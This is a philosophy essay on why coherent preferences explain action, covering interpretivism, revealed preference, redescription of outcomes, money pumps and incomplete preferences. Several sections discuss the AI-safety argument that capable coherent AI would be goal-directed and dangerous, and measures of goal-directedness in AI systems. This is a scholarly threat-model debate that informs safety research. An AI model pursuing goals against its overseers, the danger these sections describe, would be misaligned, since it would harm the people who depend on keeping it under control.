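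Coherence then explains why Mira has attitudes we can cite, but it does not cause her to go to the ticket office, just as the transitivity of length does not make any rod long. Davidson and Lewis also thought that attitudes cause actions, so an interpretivist can accept everything in the causal account except Hempel's view that an agent can have attitudes without being rational.

Clear cases of people with definite beliefs and desires but hopelessly incoherent preferences would count against interpretivism. Such cases are hard to produce, because an interpreter can accommodate apparent incoherence in several ways. Buchak suggests that if a person's preferences divide naturally into two groups, each close to a coherent set, we could say that the person is of two minds. Steve, with his seafood on holiday and his steak at lunch, might be an example. She also holds that to act is to aim at taking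 the means to one's ends, which a person can do while often failing. Both suggestions are reasonable in Steve's case, but if an interpreter could add another mind whenever the preferences didn't fit, no behaviour would count against interpretivism.

Interpretivism requires a good deal of integration, since one set of attitudes has to make sense of most of what a person does, but only as much richness as the best interpretation needs. It doesn't by itself require causal effectiveness, so its implications for the machines are uncertain. If only behaviour and circumstances count, the look-up machine has whatever attitudes the calculator has. With just 202 answers that is probably none, because "buy below 40 per cent" covers them all and no interpreter needs beliefs or desires to predict them. The question is harder for a machine on the scale of Block's. Lewis began from all the physical facts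 about Karl, including those about his insides, so an interpreter could deny that Karl has attitudes if there were only a table there. But an interpretivist who does this concedes that having attitudes depends partly on how behaviour is produced.

### Utility as a summary of choices

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a "mindless economics" in 2008. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, identify three claims in Gul and Pesendorfer's paper: only choices count as evidence for an economic theory; the content of a theory is only what it implies about choices, so two theories with the same implications are the same theory; and a theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximisation of something. On this view, explaining Mira's purchase by her utilities means showing that it belongs to a regular pattern. Choices that fit no such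 pattern, like the switch in Allais's problem, count against any particular version of the theory.

This account demands the most richness, though it seems the least demanding because it assumes nothing about Mira's mind. Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, traces this to the structural axioms, such as completeness. If utility measures a real strength of preference, Mira could maximise expected utility even with gaps in her ranking, though no representation theorem could prove that she did. If utility only redescribes her ranking, having a unique utility function is the same thing as satisfying all the axioms, including the structural ones. An economist who takes this view cannot say that the missing preferences are somewhere in Mira's head. The account also requires integration, because one utility function must fit all her choices, but it has no place for causal effectiveness.

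Dietrich and List think Gul and Pesendorfer confuse the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about how the people who used the pots lived. Likewise, an economist could observe only choices and still treat them as evidence of the preferences that caused them. Economists also have no reason to limit themselves to choices forever, since scientists in other fields keep finding ways to observe what their predecessors could not.

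Dietrich and List also argue directly that preferences and beliefs are real. In any normal science, researchers provisionally accept that whatever their best theories posit is real, unless they have independent reasons to doubt the theories. Physicists believed in quarks on these grounds. Economics is a normal science, and its best theories of choice contain functions that play the role of preferences and beliefs, so economists should accept that preferences and beliefs are real. Dietrich and List answer the objection that these functions might correspond to something other than mental states by arguing that mental states are defined at least partly by what they do. Beliefs represent the world and preferences motivate action, so whatever plays those roles is a good candidate for a belief or a preference.

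The argument can support only as much of the theory as the evidence does, and the choices Allais described are an independent reason to doubt that people's preferences are fully coherent. Dietrich and List allow for this. They say a theory may simplify the mental states it describes, and they reject as dogma the idea that every theory of choice must have agents maximise something. They mention theories in which people settle for what is good enough or follow quick rules of thumb. So even if their argument succeeds, it shows only that Mira has preferences and beliefs of some sort, not that she has the rich, integrated structure that decision theorists attribute to her.

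The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that choices reveal preferences only to someone who already knows what the agent believes. If Mira wrongly thinks the tickets have sold out, she will stay at home, though she would much rather go to the coast. An observer who equated preference with choice would conclude that she prefers to stay. Thoma (2020, *In defence of revealed preference theory*) accepts that economists need a limited amount of psychology to describe the options as the agent sees them. Under that description, Mira chose between staying at home and a pointless walk to the ticket office, so her choice is no evidence that she dislikes the coast. On this view, preference can still mean choice, because only the description of the options depends on her mind.

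Thoma values the behavioural reading because it fits consistent choices whatever their causes. She notes that researchers have applied decision theory fruitfully even to rats and pigeons, whose psychology presumably differs from ours. This is a good reason for economists to leave the causes out of their models, but it does not show that there are no causes to find.

Okasha holds that description calls for a psychological reading of the theory and that advice also needs a behavioural one. Buchak makes a point that helps explain why advice would need a behavioural reading, when one would expect it to concern what people really want. She notes that the utility function a representation theorem supplies may not match the real strengths of an agent's desires. Suppose Mira's desires for the trip, the money and nothing have strengths 1, 0.6 and 0, but she chooses as if they were the squares, 1,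 0.36 and 0. She still obeys every axiom. When the chance of a strike is 0.5, she buys the ticket because 0.5 is more than 0.36, although by her real desires the money is worth more, at 0.6. She has followed advice to obey the axioms but not advice to maximise the expectation of her real desires, and arguments for the axioms give her no reason to change.

Gul and Pesendorfer would have to treat the two machines as the same, since they give the same answer to every entry. Dietrich and List deny that identical choices settle the matter. They discuss an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a dinner guest takes the medium apple when there is also a large one and a small one, but takes the small apple once the large one has gone. Her choices fit two explanations, that she is following a rule of good manners or that she wants her hosts to think well of her. But the account she would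 give of herself depends on which is true, and she might behave differently when nobody was watching. Similarly, we could tell the machines apart by opening them or by seeing what it takes to extend them. If the carrier starts selling a cheaper ticket, the engineer can add one utility to the calculator and get an answer for every chance of a strike, while the look-up machine needs a new row for each of the 101 percentages. Gul and Pesendorfer could fairly reply that an extended machine is a different machine, with different choices. But economists often want to know how people will respond to options that don't exist yet, and for that purpose the difference between the machines matters.

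### Conduct that makes sense to the agent

In "The Story of Rational Action" (1993), Velleman argued that the reason to obey the axioms of decision theory is that people have an interest in understanding their own conduct, not that obeying gets them more of what they want. Someone whose preferences broke the axioms could not understand those preferences as expressing any definite values and beliefs. Decision theory offers one kind of story about conduct, in which each act follows from how much the person values its possible outcomes and how likely they think those outcomes are. Velleman gave the axioms only qualified support, because other kinds of story might also make conduct intelligible.

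On this account, Mira is coherent because she understands what she is doing and wants to keep it intelligible. After buying a ticket, she packs partly because packing makes sense for someone about to travel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* groups Velleman with Christine Korsgaard, who holds that an act belongs to an agent only if it comes from the person as a whole. Korsgaard compares a person to a state, whose constitution determines which events count as the state's own acts. Just as a riot is not an act of parliament, an impulse that merely wins out over the rest of Mira would not count as her decision.

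Other philosophers think we can make sense of actions without any ranking of prospects. In the encyclopedia's example, someone chopping nuts is asked why and answers that she is making a salad. Her answer explains one action by placing it within a larger one, and it mentions no mental state. Michael Thompson argues that even "because I want to make a salad" doesn't name a desire that causes the chopping. On his view, it places the speaker at an early stage of making a salad, before she would say that she intends to make one. Similarly, we could say that Mira is packing because she is going to the coast. This explains the packing but not why she chose the coast over the money, which her utilities were supposed to explain.

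The intelligibility account requires integration as the agent sees it, and only as much richness as her story needs. Her wish to make sense must also guide what she does, which is a kind of causal effectiveness. People can invent a sensible story afterwards for a choice that had quite different causes, but such a story does not explain the choice. The account also could not explain coherent choices by creatures with no conception of themselves. It does not apply to either machine, since neither has such a conception. If an engineer made both machines print "because the money is worth 0.6" beside each recommendation of a ticket, the sentence would correctly describe how the calculator works but not how the look-up machine works, and it would not influence either machine's recommendations.

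### Coherence as a by-product of responding to reasons

Kolodny's "How Does Coherence Matter?" (2007) begins with beliefs. Suppose Mira believes both that the trains will run on Friday and that a strike will stop them. Kolodny suggests that her only mistake may be holding at least one of these beliefs without sufficient reason, since her evidence can't adequately support both. There may be no separate rule against contradicting herself, natural as it is to say that she has broken one. Someone who believed only what the evidence supported would be consistent without trying to be. In "Why Be Disposed to Be Coherent?" (2008), Kolodny doubted that we have reason to want a disposition to be coherent for its own sake.

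Buchak notes that one could extend the idea to preferences. Their consistency might be merely an effect of preferring what one has reason to prefer, given one's beliefs and desires. The thermometers in a room agree because each responds to the temperature, and nobody explains one reading by its agreement with the others. Likewise, on this view, Mira's reasons and her sensitivity to them explain why she bought the ticket and why she packed, and the fact that the two acts fit together explains nothing further about either.

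The account makes none of the three demands on coherent attitudes, but it makes a comparable demand, that Mira respond correctly to reasons in a wide range of situations. Its hardest cases are those in which reasons don't settle the choice. If Mira has as much reason to visit the hills as the coast, she could change her mind every hour and still be responding correctly to her reasons. If people in her position reliably stick to one destination, something else must explain this. It could be a further reason, such as the trouble of changing a booking, or a concern for consistency itself.

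The machines show what is right in this account. The calculator's answers fit together because the same stored numbers produce all of them, but their fitting together does not help to produce any of them. Similarly, an engineer who filled in the look-up machine's rows one at a time, and judged each case correctly, would end up with a coherent table without ever comparing two rows. So the claim that coherent attitudes explain an action is different from the claim that their coherence explains it. The causal account needs only the first claim, which Kolodny's argument does not affect. Coherence itself would be a cause only if some process detected conflicts and removed them, as a program could by comparing the rows of the table and correcting any that didn't match. People sometimes do this. If Mira noticed that she had told her friend to keep the money and then declined her own refund when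 the odds were the same, she might well change her mind about one of the two cases.

### Whether "because she preferred it" is empty

A doctor in a play by Molière explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a power to make them sleep. If a preference is only a disposition to choose, then "Mira chose the trip because she preferred it" looks equally empty, since it means only that she chose the trip because she was disposed to choose it. This objection is most serious for economists who identify preference with choice, but it also threatens Hempel's account, which treats rationality as a disposition.

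Economists have a good reply, which Dekel and Lipman (2009) illustrate in *How (Not) to Do Decision Theory* with a man who buys insurance. We could say that he just likes buying insurance. This fits the facts but predicts only that he will buy more of it. If we say instead that he dislikes risk, we can also predict how he will invest his savings. Both explanations may cite only a disposition, but the second connects his insurance purchases to his investments, which would otherwise seem unrelated.

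Mira's utility of 0.6 for the money works the same way. An observer who has learned it from her ticket purchases can predict that she won't give up the money for an even chance of the trip, which is worth only 0.5 to her. He can also predict that she will prefer a raffle with an even chance of the trip or the money, worth 0.8, to a lottery with a 0.75 chance of the trip and otherwise nothing. The explanation has content because the disposition covers these other choices, and either prediction could fail. If the disposition covered only her choice between the trip and the money on one day, the explanation would be as empty as the one Molière mocked.

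Thoma answers differently. She thinks preferences in the economists' sense are patterns from which we can infer coarser attitudes, and that they don't explain choices directly. Mira's choices might show, for example, that she longs to get out of the city, and this longing explains the purchase in the ordinary way. Her preference is then evidence for that explanation.

The look-up machine passes the test set by the economists' reply. After seeing a few dozen of the machine's answers, an observer could guess that it recommends the ticket below 40 per cent and predict nearly all the rest. This rule unifies the answers, but nothing inside the machine corresponds to it. If a misprint had put the wrong answer in the row for 23 per cent, the observer couldn't have predicted it from the rule. A disposition can therefore unify and predict choices that have no common cause. The economists' reply helps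 if we want choices unified and predicted, but it doesn't show that they have a common cause, which the causal account needs.

Dekel and Lipman also think economists should want more than prediction. They imagine a box that perfectly predicts what an agent will choose from any set of options. An economist using it to design the best possible auction for that agent could not reason about how the agent would respond, and would have to test every possible set of rules. They therefore value what they call the story of a model, such as the story that people form beliefs and act on them. A plausible story gives economists more confidence in predictions about new situations and helps them extend the model. Dekel and Lipman don't require the story to be literally true, and for building models this seems right. But the claim that Mira's credences and utilities made her buy the ticket requires the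 story to be at least roughly true.

The reply to Molière also assumes that a failed prediction counts against the explanation. Suppose Mira turns down the raffle and takes the lottery. An observer who wanted to keep his figure of 0.6 could say that, for her, winning the trip in a raffle is a different outcome from winning it in a lottery, and that she likes it less. If he may do this every time, the preferences he attributes to her will fit whatever she does and explain none of it.

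## How outcomes must be described for coherence to rule anything out

An observer violates no axiom if he defends his figure of 0.6 by treating a raffle win and a lottery win as different outcomes. Transitivity and independence constrain how an agent ranks outcomes, but they don't specify when two outcomes count as the same.

### Maurice's holiday

The philosopher John Broome made this point in *Weighing Goods* (1991) with the example of a man called Maurice. Maurice chooses Rome over a mountaineering trip because mountains frighten him, and home over Rome because sightseeing bores him. But given a choice between home and the mountains, he goes to the mountains, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home. His preferences therefore seem to violate transitivity.

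Maurice can reply that he has four outcomes in mind, not three, because staying at home makes him a coward if he has refused the mountains but not if he has only refused Rome. He ranks staying at home after refusing Rome first, then going to Rome, then mountaineering, then staying at home after refusing the mountains. Utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0 fit all his choices, so his preferences no longer form a cycle. Transitivity still requires him to prefer the first outcome to the last, but no single offer includes both ways of staying at home, so we can't observe him choosing between them.

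The same move makes the choices of people who switch in Allais's problem consistent with independence. Let $2,500 be worth 1, $2,400 be worth 0.9 and winning nothing be worth 0. When tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option, the option with the $2,500 prize is worth 0.33 and the other is worth 0.306, so they choose the option with the larger prize. When they could have had $2,400 for certain, winning nothing also brings bitter regret. If we count "nothing, having turned down a certain $2,400" as a separate outcome worth −5, the lottery is worth 0.874 and the certain sum is worth 0.9, so they take the certain sum.

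### A utility function for any behaviour

These redescriptions are special cases of a general result. Take any rule of behaviour, however foolish, that specifies an action for every sequence of observations and earlier actions. Let an outcome be a complete history of everything the agent observes and does, and define

U(history) = 1 if every action in the history follows the rule, and 0 otherwise.

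An agent that follows the rule is certain to get a utility of 1, whatever the world does and whatever the agent's credences are. No history is worth more than 1, so no alternative can have a higher expected utility, and the agent therefore maximises expected utility. If the agent is a robot that never moves, U gives 1 to every history in which it stays still.

*Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (Shah 2018) uses a version of this proof against a popular argument about artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that incoherent agents choose options that are plainly worse by their own standards. A very capable agent would remove any such failure that a human could spot, so it should look coherent to us. Many people infer that it will maximise expected utility and therefore be dangerous. Shah accepts that capable agents will look coherent. He objects that the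 danger comes from agents that pursue goals, and that a motionless robot is as coherent as any other agent.

Shah's proof shows that an agent can maximise the expectation of some utility function without working towards any result in the world. It does not show that advanced AI systems will lack goals. Shah distinguishes the claim that intelligence alone implies goals from the claim that people are likely to build systems with goals, and his proof concerns only the first. It also does not undermine the advice that anyone who cares about particular outcomes should rank them consistently. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies to Shah that agents still face pressures to become coherent. This seems right for an agent that already cares about results and pursues them inconsistently. But an agent that perfectly satisfies U has no inconsistency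 to remove, so the reply needs a premise about what agents care about.

U is useless as an explanation because nobody can write it down without already knowing the rule, so it predicts nothing that the rule doesn't. Saying "it stayed still because it preferred to" is then as empty as saying, like Molière's doctor, that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, looked for a reading of Yudkowsky's argument that avoids Shah's objection. The axioms concern preferences at one moment, while Yudkowsky was describing behaviour over time. In one of his examples, a traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco, ending up back at the start and $150 poorer. If an outcome is the whole history of the world, this isn't incoherent,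 because the traveller may prefer histories that contain a round trip.

Suppose instead that an outcome is the state of the world at an instant. Ngo finds that this definition rules out reasonable goals. An author may want at least one person to read her book in each of the next thousand years, but the state of the world in the final year might not show whether anyone read it in the four hundredth. Shah gave Ngo the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song and would not be satisfied if he played only the last note and falsely believed he had played the rest.

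On this reading, even the traveller doesn't count as incoherent, because the traveller comes back sunburnt, slightly older and with new memories, and so in a different state. No axiom requires the traveller to ignore these differences, though we normally would. Leaving memories out of the description would create a new problem, because someone who visits a worse place to learn something and then returns would count as incoherent. Ngo concludes that we should stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and instead talk about goal-directedness, which is explicitly a matter of judgement. He later lost confidence in his two definitions of an outcome, though not in the broad argument.

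### Who decides when two outcomes differ

Broome proposes counting outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If cowardice is a reason to avoid an outcome, being at home counts as two different outcomes for Maurice, and his preferences are coherent. But being in San Francisco is a single outcome for the traveller if nothing about a pointless loop makes it worth $150, so the traveller's preferences are still cyclic. Broome notes that we could instead describe outcomes as finely as we like and require rational people to be indifferent between some of them.

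Either way, the theory needs a standard for which preferences are reasonable. This is a large concession, since the axioms were supposed to leave people free to want anything. Broome uses this point to argue against moderate Humeanism, the view that any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable. If he is right, we can't tell whether preferences are coherent until we have decided which differences between outcomes are worth caring about.

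*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* defends the moderate Humean by arguing that decision theory assumes someone has already represented the problem in a way that captures everything relevant to the agent, and does not specify how to do so. This describes the theory fairly, but it means that whether Maurice counts as coherent depends as much on the representation as on Maurice, and we need some other theory to determine whether the representation is right. Filipović, in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, shares the worry that redescription makes the axioms vacuous, and proposes that transitivity is not a universal requirement. On that proposal, Maurice could have a genuine cycle of preferences and still be rational.

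James Dreier lets the agent settle whether two outcomes differ. In *Rational preference* (1996), he grants that choices alone can never reveal intransitive preferences, because the options on different occasions always differ in some way. He proposes asking people whether they were distinguishing the outcomes when they chose. Maurice will say that he was thinking about cowardice, so he was distinguishing them. If the traveller says that San Francisco was the same outcome each time, we can conclude that his preferences are intransitive.

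Dreier's version is better suited to explaining action than Broome's, because a difference that Maurice cares about can move him even if he has no good reason to care. It doesn't help economists who identify preference with choice, because it relies on what people say. People can also be wrong about why they chose, but we can check their answers. Suppose Maurice has climbed the mountain twice and has nothing left to prove. If he was avoiding cowardice, we should expect him to stay at home now, and if he still sets off for the mountains, his redescription was an excuse.

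Kim (2012), in *The Context-Sensitivity of Rationality and Knowledge*, ties the description of outcomes to the decision at hand. An agent's goal in a decision determines which possibilities are relevant, and the agent constructs preferences over those. The axioms can then rule out some preferences within each decision. But Maurice could describe home one way when thinking about courage and another way when thinking about comfort, and his attitudes would then be no more integrated than Steve's attitudes to seafood and steak.

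### Limiting what utility can depend on

Another way to give the axioms content is to limit what the utility function can depend on. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* limits it to the state of the world at some final time. Suppose the traveller can stay where he is or travel free to either of the other two cities. He goes round in a circle, from San Francisco to San Jose, from San Jose to Berkeley, and from Berkeley to San Francisco. If his last move starts in San Francisco, going to San Jose is optimal only if San Jose is at least as good a place to end up as the other two cities. The same reasoning applies to Berkeley and to San Francisco, so all three must be equally good. Going round is therefore optimal only for someone who doesn't care where he ends up, and the same is true of always staying put.

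The general proof works backwards from the final states. The value of an earlier state is the value of the best final state the agent can still reach from it. If a rule picks A over B from one state and B over A from another, the rule is optimal only if A and B are equally valuable. When a chain of such equalities links all the final states, the rule is optimal only if they are all equally valuable. The theorem excludes exactly these rules, and it doesn't assume that anyone is trying to exploit the agent.

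The theorem is a real result, but it covers only agents that know what state they are in and what each action will lead to. The proof fails if they are unsure of their state. If utility can also depend on events along the way, any rule is optimal again. The theorem therefore applies to agents whose long-range goals outweigh their immediate ones, which excludes Ngo's author and musician.

The theorem doesn't solve the problem of the sunburn either. If a state includes a full record of the past, no two states can lead to the same later state, so the traveller never faces the same pair of options from two different states and can't choose inconsistently between them. The theorem rules out travelling in a circle only if we count San Francisco with a sunburn and San Francisco without one as the same state.

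We might instead allow only simple utility functions. Most rules of behaviour are long lists with no pattern, and U for such a rule is as long as the list, so this restriction would exclude most of the trivial cases. But it wouldn't exclude the motionless robot, because "1 if it never moves, otherwise 0" is about as simple as a utility function can be.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe a further problem with relying on simplicity, which Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann identified in 2018. Favouring simple hypotheses doesn't distinguish someone who maximises a utility function from someone who minimises its negative. Mira's purchase fits maximising 1, 0.6 and 0 and minimising −1, −0.6 and 0 equally well, and neither description is much longer than the other. We can reasonably assume that Mira is maximising, but we can't infer it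 from her choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think expected utility theory is only weakly informative about what AI systems will do, and suggest studying the systems' mechanisms and the economic or evolutionary pressures on them.

### Measuring goal-directedness

Some researchers ask how well a limited class of utility functions accounts for an agent's behaviour, rather than whether the agent maximises utility. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott and colleagues find the function in the class that best predicts the agent's choices, assuming that the agent tends to pick better options but sometimes makes mistakes. They then score the agent by how much better this function predicts its choices than random guessing does.

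The score for the traveller's last move depends on which class of utility functions is allowed. Suppose he starts equally often from each city, and utility can depend only on where he ends up. If he always goes to Berkeley, a strong liking for Berkeley predicts his move perfectly, and he scores log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If he goes round the cities, he ends up equally often in each, so no ranking of cities predicts his move better than guessing, and he scores 0. If utility can also depend on the journey, a liking for the three journeys he makes when going round predicts his move perfectly, and he scores 1.58 bits.

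*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) uses a ratio of two probabilities. The first is the chance of getting a given rule by drawing rewards at random and then finding a nearly optimal rule for them. The second is the chance of drawing that rule at random from all possible rules. For the last move there are 27 rules, since each of three cities has three possible destinations. Suppose the rewards are for destinations and we consider only exactly optimal rules. Then "always go to Berkeley" has a chance of 1/3 when we draw rewards and 1/27 when we draw rules, so its ratio is 9. Going round has a ratio of 0. If we draw a separate reward for each journey, every rule has a ratio of 1, so the measure can't distinguish between rules.

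Xu and Rivera tested the approach on 10,000 randomly generated worlds, each with ten states and four actions. They computed optimal rules for half of the worlds and gave the other half random rules, then trained a program to tell the two kinds of rules apart. The most useful clue was whether a rule kept the agent in the same state. Rules that the program rated as more goal-directed kept the agent in place less often and led it through states with more ways out. This is some evidence that the measure captures more than the choice of formula, though the worlds were tiny.

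Xu and Rivera also trained copies of the language model Llama 2 with feedback on either a single word fragment or all of the text. A program that examined the models' internal activity could partly identify which training each had received. They treat the two kinds of training as analogous to rare and frequent rewards, but detecting how a model was trained doesn't show that it has a goal.

These measures make the choice of outcomes explicit and allow degrees. They also share a limitation with interpretivism, which Xu and Rivera adopt in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's version. A score based on behaviour must be the same for the calculator and the look-up machine, so it can't show that a stored utility causes the behaviour.

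### One description for three purposes

José Luis Bermúdez argued in 2009 that no single way of describing outcomes allows decision theory to guide action, assess it and explain it. In her review of his book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Buchak illustrates the problem with an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, in which a disease threatens 600 people. People tend to choose a programme that saves 200 of them for certain over one with a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the same programmes are described as one in which 400 die and one with a two-thirds chance that all 600 die, people tend to choose the second.

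If we treat "200 are saved" and "400 die" as one outcome, we can criticise people whose choice changes with the wording, but we can't explain the change, because the explanation has to mention the wording. The philosopher Frederic Schick would explain choices by how people understand outcomes, as well as by their beliefs and desires. He describes a surgeon for whom "the patient lives" and "the murderer lives" have different utilities, though they report the same fact about the same man. His account explains what the surgeon does but provides no standard for judging how the surgeon sees his patient.

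Bermúdez thinks Broome's rule also fails as a method of assessment, because to apply it we must already know which preferences are rational, which is what we wanted to learn from the theory. This objection is hasty if we have independent grounds for thinking, say, that a change of wording is no reason to let people die. But then the criticism rests mainly on those grounds rather than on the axioms.

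Bermúdez goes further and concludes that decision theory can't serve any of the three purposes, because each depends on the others. In his view, for example, a theory can set a standard for agents only if they can use it to deliberate. Buchak is unconvinced, because we can criticise someone for setting up a decision badly even if no decision theory could have helped them set it up better. A theory can therefore set a standard without being a guide to deliberation.

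Her reply allows different descriptions for different purposes. We can explain the choices about the disease by describing two outcomes, as people saw them, and criticise the same choices by describing only one. But people who switch are coherent under the first description and incoherent under the second, so a theorist who says that coherence explains their choices must also say which description he means.

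## How one set of preferences is supposed to connect choices over time

Even once we've settled how to describe outcomes, someone could obey all four axioms on Monday and obey them again on Friday with a completely different ranking. The usual argument that preferences should also be consistent across a series of choices is the money pump, in which someone accepts trades that each look good at the time but together leave them with a loss.

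### Three cups of coffee

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives an example of how an ordinary person could come to have circular preferences. A café customer, whom we can call Tomas, can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar in his coffee and two, or between two and three. When he can't taste a difference, he prefers less sugar, so he prefers one lump (A) to two (B), and two to three (C). But he can tell three lumps from one, and because he has a sweet tooth, he prefers C to A. Suppose he would pay up to 25 cents to act on any of these preferences.

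Tomas is holding A. The waiter offers him C in exchange for A and 10 cents, and he accepts because he prefers C. The waiter then offers B for C and 10 cents, and he accepts again. The waiter then offers A for B and 10 cents. Tomas accepts, so he now has the coffee he started with and 30 cents less, and the waiter can offer the same three trades again.

If Tomas knows all the offers in advance, he can protect himself by working backwards from the last one (backward induction). Once he holds B, he will pay to get back to A, so swapping C for B means ending up with A and 30 cents less. He would rather have C and be only 10 cents down, so he will refuse that swap. He therefore makes only the first swap, paying 10 cents for a cup he prefers to A, and has nothing to regret. A pump that works only on people who don't know what is coming is a weak argument, because anyone can lose money to someone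 who knows more.

Looking ahead does not make Tomas safe, however. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, showed that a persistent exploiter can still win, and in Gustafsson's presentation he does it by repeating offers that the agent has refused. But this pump works only if Tomas trusts himself to choose rationally at every later offer, even after he has already chosen irrationally. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, removed the problem by asking for the payment first. The waiter makes up to three offers, and stops as soon as Tomas accepts one:

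1. Tomas pays 10 cents and keeps A.
2. Tomas swaps A for B, free of charge.
3. Tomas swaps A for C, free of charge.

If the waiter offered C, Tomas would take it. Refusing B would therefore get him C, and he prefers B to C, so he would take B. Refusing to pay would therefore get him B, and he prefers A to B even at a cost of 10 cents. So he pays 10 cents for A, the coffee already in his hand, which he could have kept for nothing by refusing every offer. He pays at once and the waiter leaves, so the argument doesn't depend on how he would behave after a mistake. If his preferences would stay the same with a penny added to every cup, Gustafsson can lengthen the sequence until Tomas pays more than $1,000,000.

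### Myopic, sophisticated and resolute choice

When Tomas treated each offer as if it were the only choice he would ever make, he was choosing myopically. When he predicted his later choices and took them into account, he was making what philosophers call a sophisticated choice. He could also choose resolutely, by settling on a plan at the start and carrying it out even if he later preferred to do something else. The table shows what he ends up with under each method, both when the waiter charges for every swap and when he asks for payment first.

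| | 10 cents for every swap | Payment first |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | A, 30 cents poorer | C, nothing paid |
| Sophisticated | C, 10 cents poorer | A, 10 cents poorer |
| Resolute, with a plan to keep A | A, nothing paid | A, nothing paid |

When the waiter asks for payment first, Tomas loses money because he looks ahead. If he were myopic, he would see no point in paying for his own coffee, turn down B because he prefers A, and then take C.

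If Tomas is resolute, he never pays for what he already has, but it is hard to say why he keeps to his plan. He can't have chosen it by his preferences alone, since for each of the three cups there is another he would rather have. At the last offer he also turns down C, which he prefers to what he has and could get for free. If he still prefers C when he refuses it, his plan, rather than his preference, explains the refusal. If he has stopped preferring C, his preferences are no longer cyclic, and Gustafsson counts this as a success for the money pump. He might instead care about keeping to plans, so that getting C by breaking a plan is a different and worse outcome than simply getting C. But then he is redescribing outcomes as Maurice did, and we need to know whether he may reasonably care about the difference.

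Gustafsson rejects acting on a plan against one's preferences. He assumes decision-tree separability, the principle that whether an option is rational at a given point in a decision depends only on what the agent can still reach from there.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed proposed another defence in 2017. Tomas should avoid, whenever he can, any option that leads to a result he would have ruled out if he had chosen among all the possible results at the start. He would have ruled out paying for A, so he refuses to pay. Gustafsson replies with a case in which Tomas holds a lottery ticket that gives him A, B or C with equal chances. Before the draw, the waiter offers to take 10 cents and leave him alone. If Tomas refuses, the waiter will return after the draw and offer him, for 20 cents, whichever cup he prefers to the one he has drawn, and Tomas knows that he will accept. Refusing therefore gives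 him an equal chance of each cup and costs 20 cents, while paying now gives him the same chances for 10 cents. He would have ruled out both results at the start, so Ahmed's rule gives him no reason to choose one over the other, and he pays the 10 cents because it is the smaller amount.

### Options that an agent has not ranked

Unlike Tomas, who has too many preferences to fit into one ranking, some agents have too few. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) gives the example of someone, whom we can call Ines, who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album.

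Adding a small bonus to one option can show whether a lack of preference is just indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gets an eleventh. If Ines still has no preference when the egg comes with an extra dollar, she isn't indifferent between the egg and the album. Her preferences are incomplete, with what Thornley calls a preferential gap between the two. So completeness isn't trivial even for someone who thinks of preferences as dispositions to choose. Ines must end up with one or the other, but her choice may be arbitrary, and an extra dollar may not affect it.

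Ines starts with the egg and the dollar (A+), which she prefers to the egg alone (A). She doesn't rank the album (B) against either. She has no objection to swapping A+ for B, or to then swapping B for A. If she makes both swaps, she loses a dollar and gains nothing. She has then followed a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy would have been better for her in one respect and worse in none.

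The same loss can occur without any trader. In *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Hedden (2012) imagines someone choosing between a scuba trip to Australia and a safari in Botswana. She prefers neither trip, and adding $50 to either would not make her prefer it. Each ticket is in its own box, and she puts $50 in one of the boxes before choosing which box to take. Her preferences allow her to put the money in with the scuba ticket and then take the safari, even though she would rather have the safari and the $50.

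Tomas had to pay, given his preferences and foresight. Ines's preferences allow her to lose the dollar but don't require it. She could have kept the egg and the dollar, or kept the album, without acting against any of her preferences.

### The dispute over coherence theorems

Yudkowsky's argument that capable agents will look coherent depends on a general connection between incoherence and loss. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) introduces this connection with the example of Alice, who starts with eight apples and an orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, and then another orange for three apples. This leaves her with five apples and one orange, so she has lost three apples for nothing. No exchange rate fits her trades, because she treats an orange as worth at least four apples in the first trade and no more than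 two in the second. Yudkowsky thinks that whenever no consistent set of values fits an agent's choices, the agent is following a dominated strategy.

He extends the point to uncertain choices with a version of Allais's problem. A switch starts at A, and a coin is tossed. On heads the player gets nothing, wherever the switch is. On tails he gets $1 million if the switch is at A, and a 90 per cent chance of $5 million if it is at B. Before the toss, then, A gives him a 50 per cent chance of $1 million and B gives him a 45 per cent chance of $5 million. Like many people, he prefers the chance at the bigger prize, so he pays a penny to move the switch to B. The coin lands tails. He prefers the certain $1 million that A now offers, so he pays another penny to move the switch back. As with Tomas's first three trades, foresight would prevent the loss, because a player who knew he would move the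 switch back would leave it at A.

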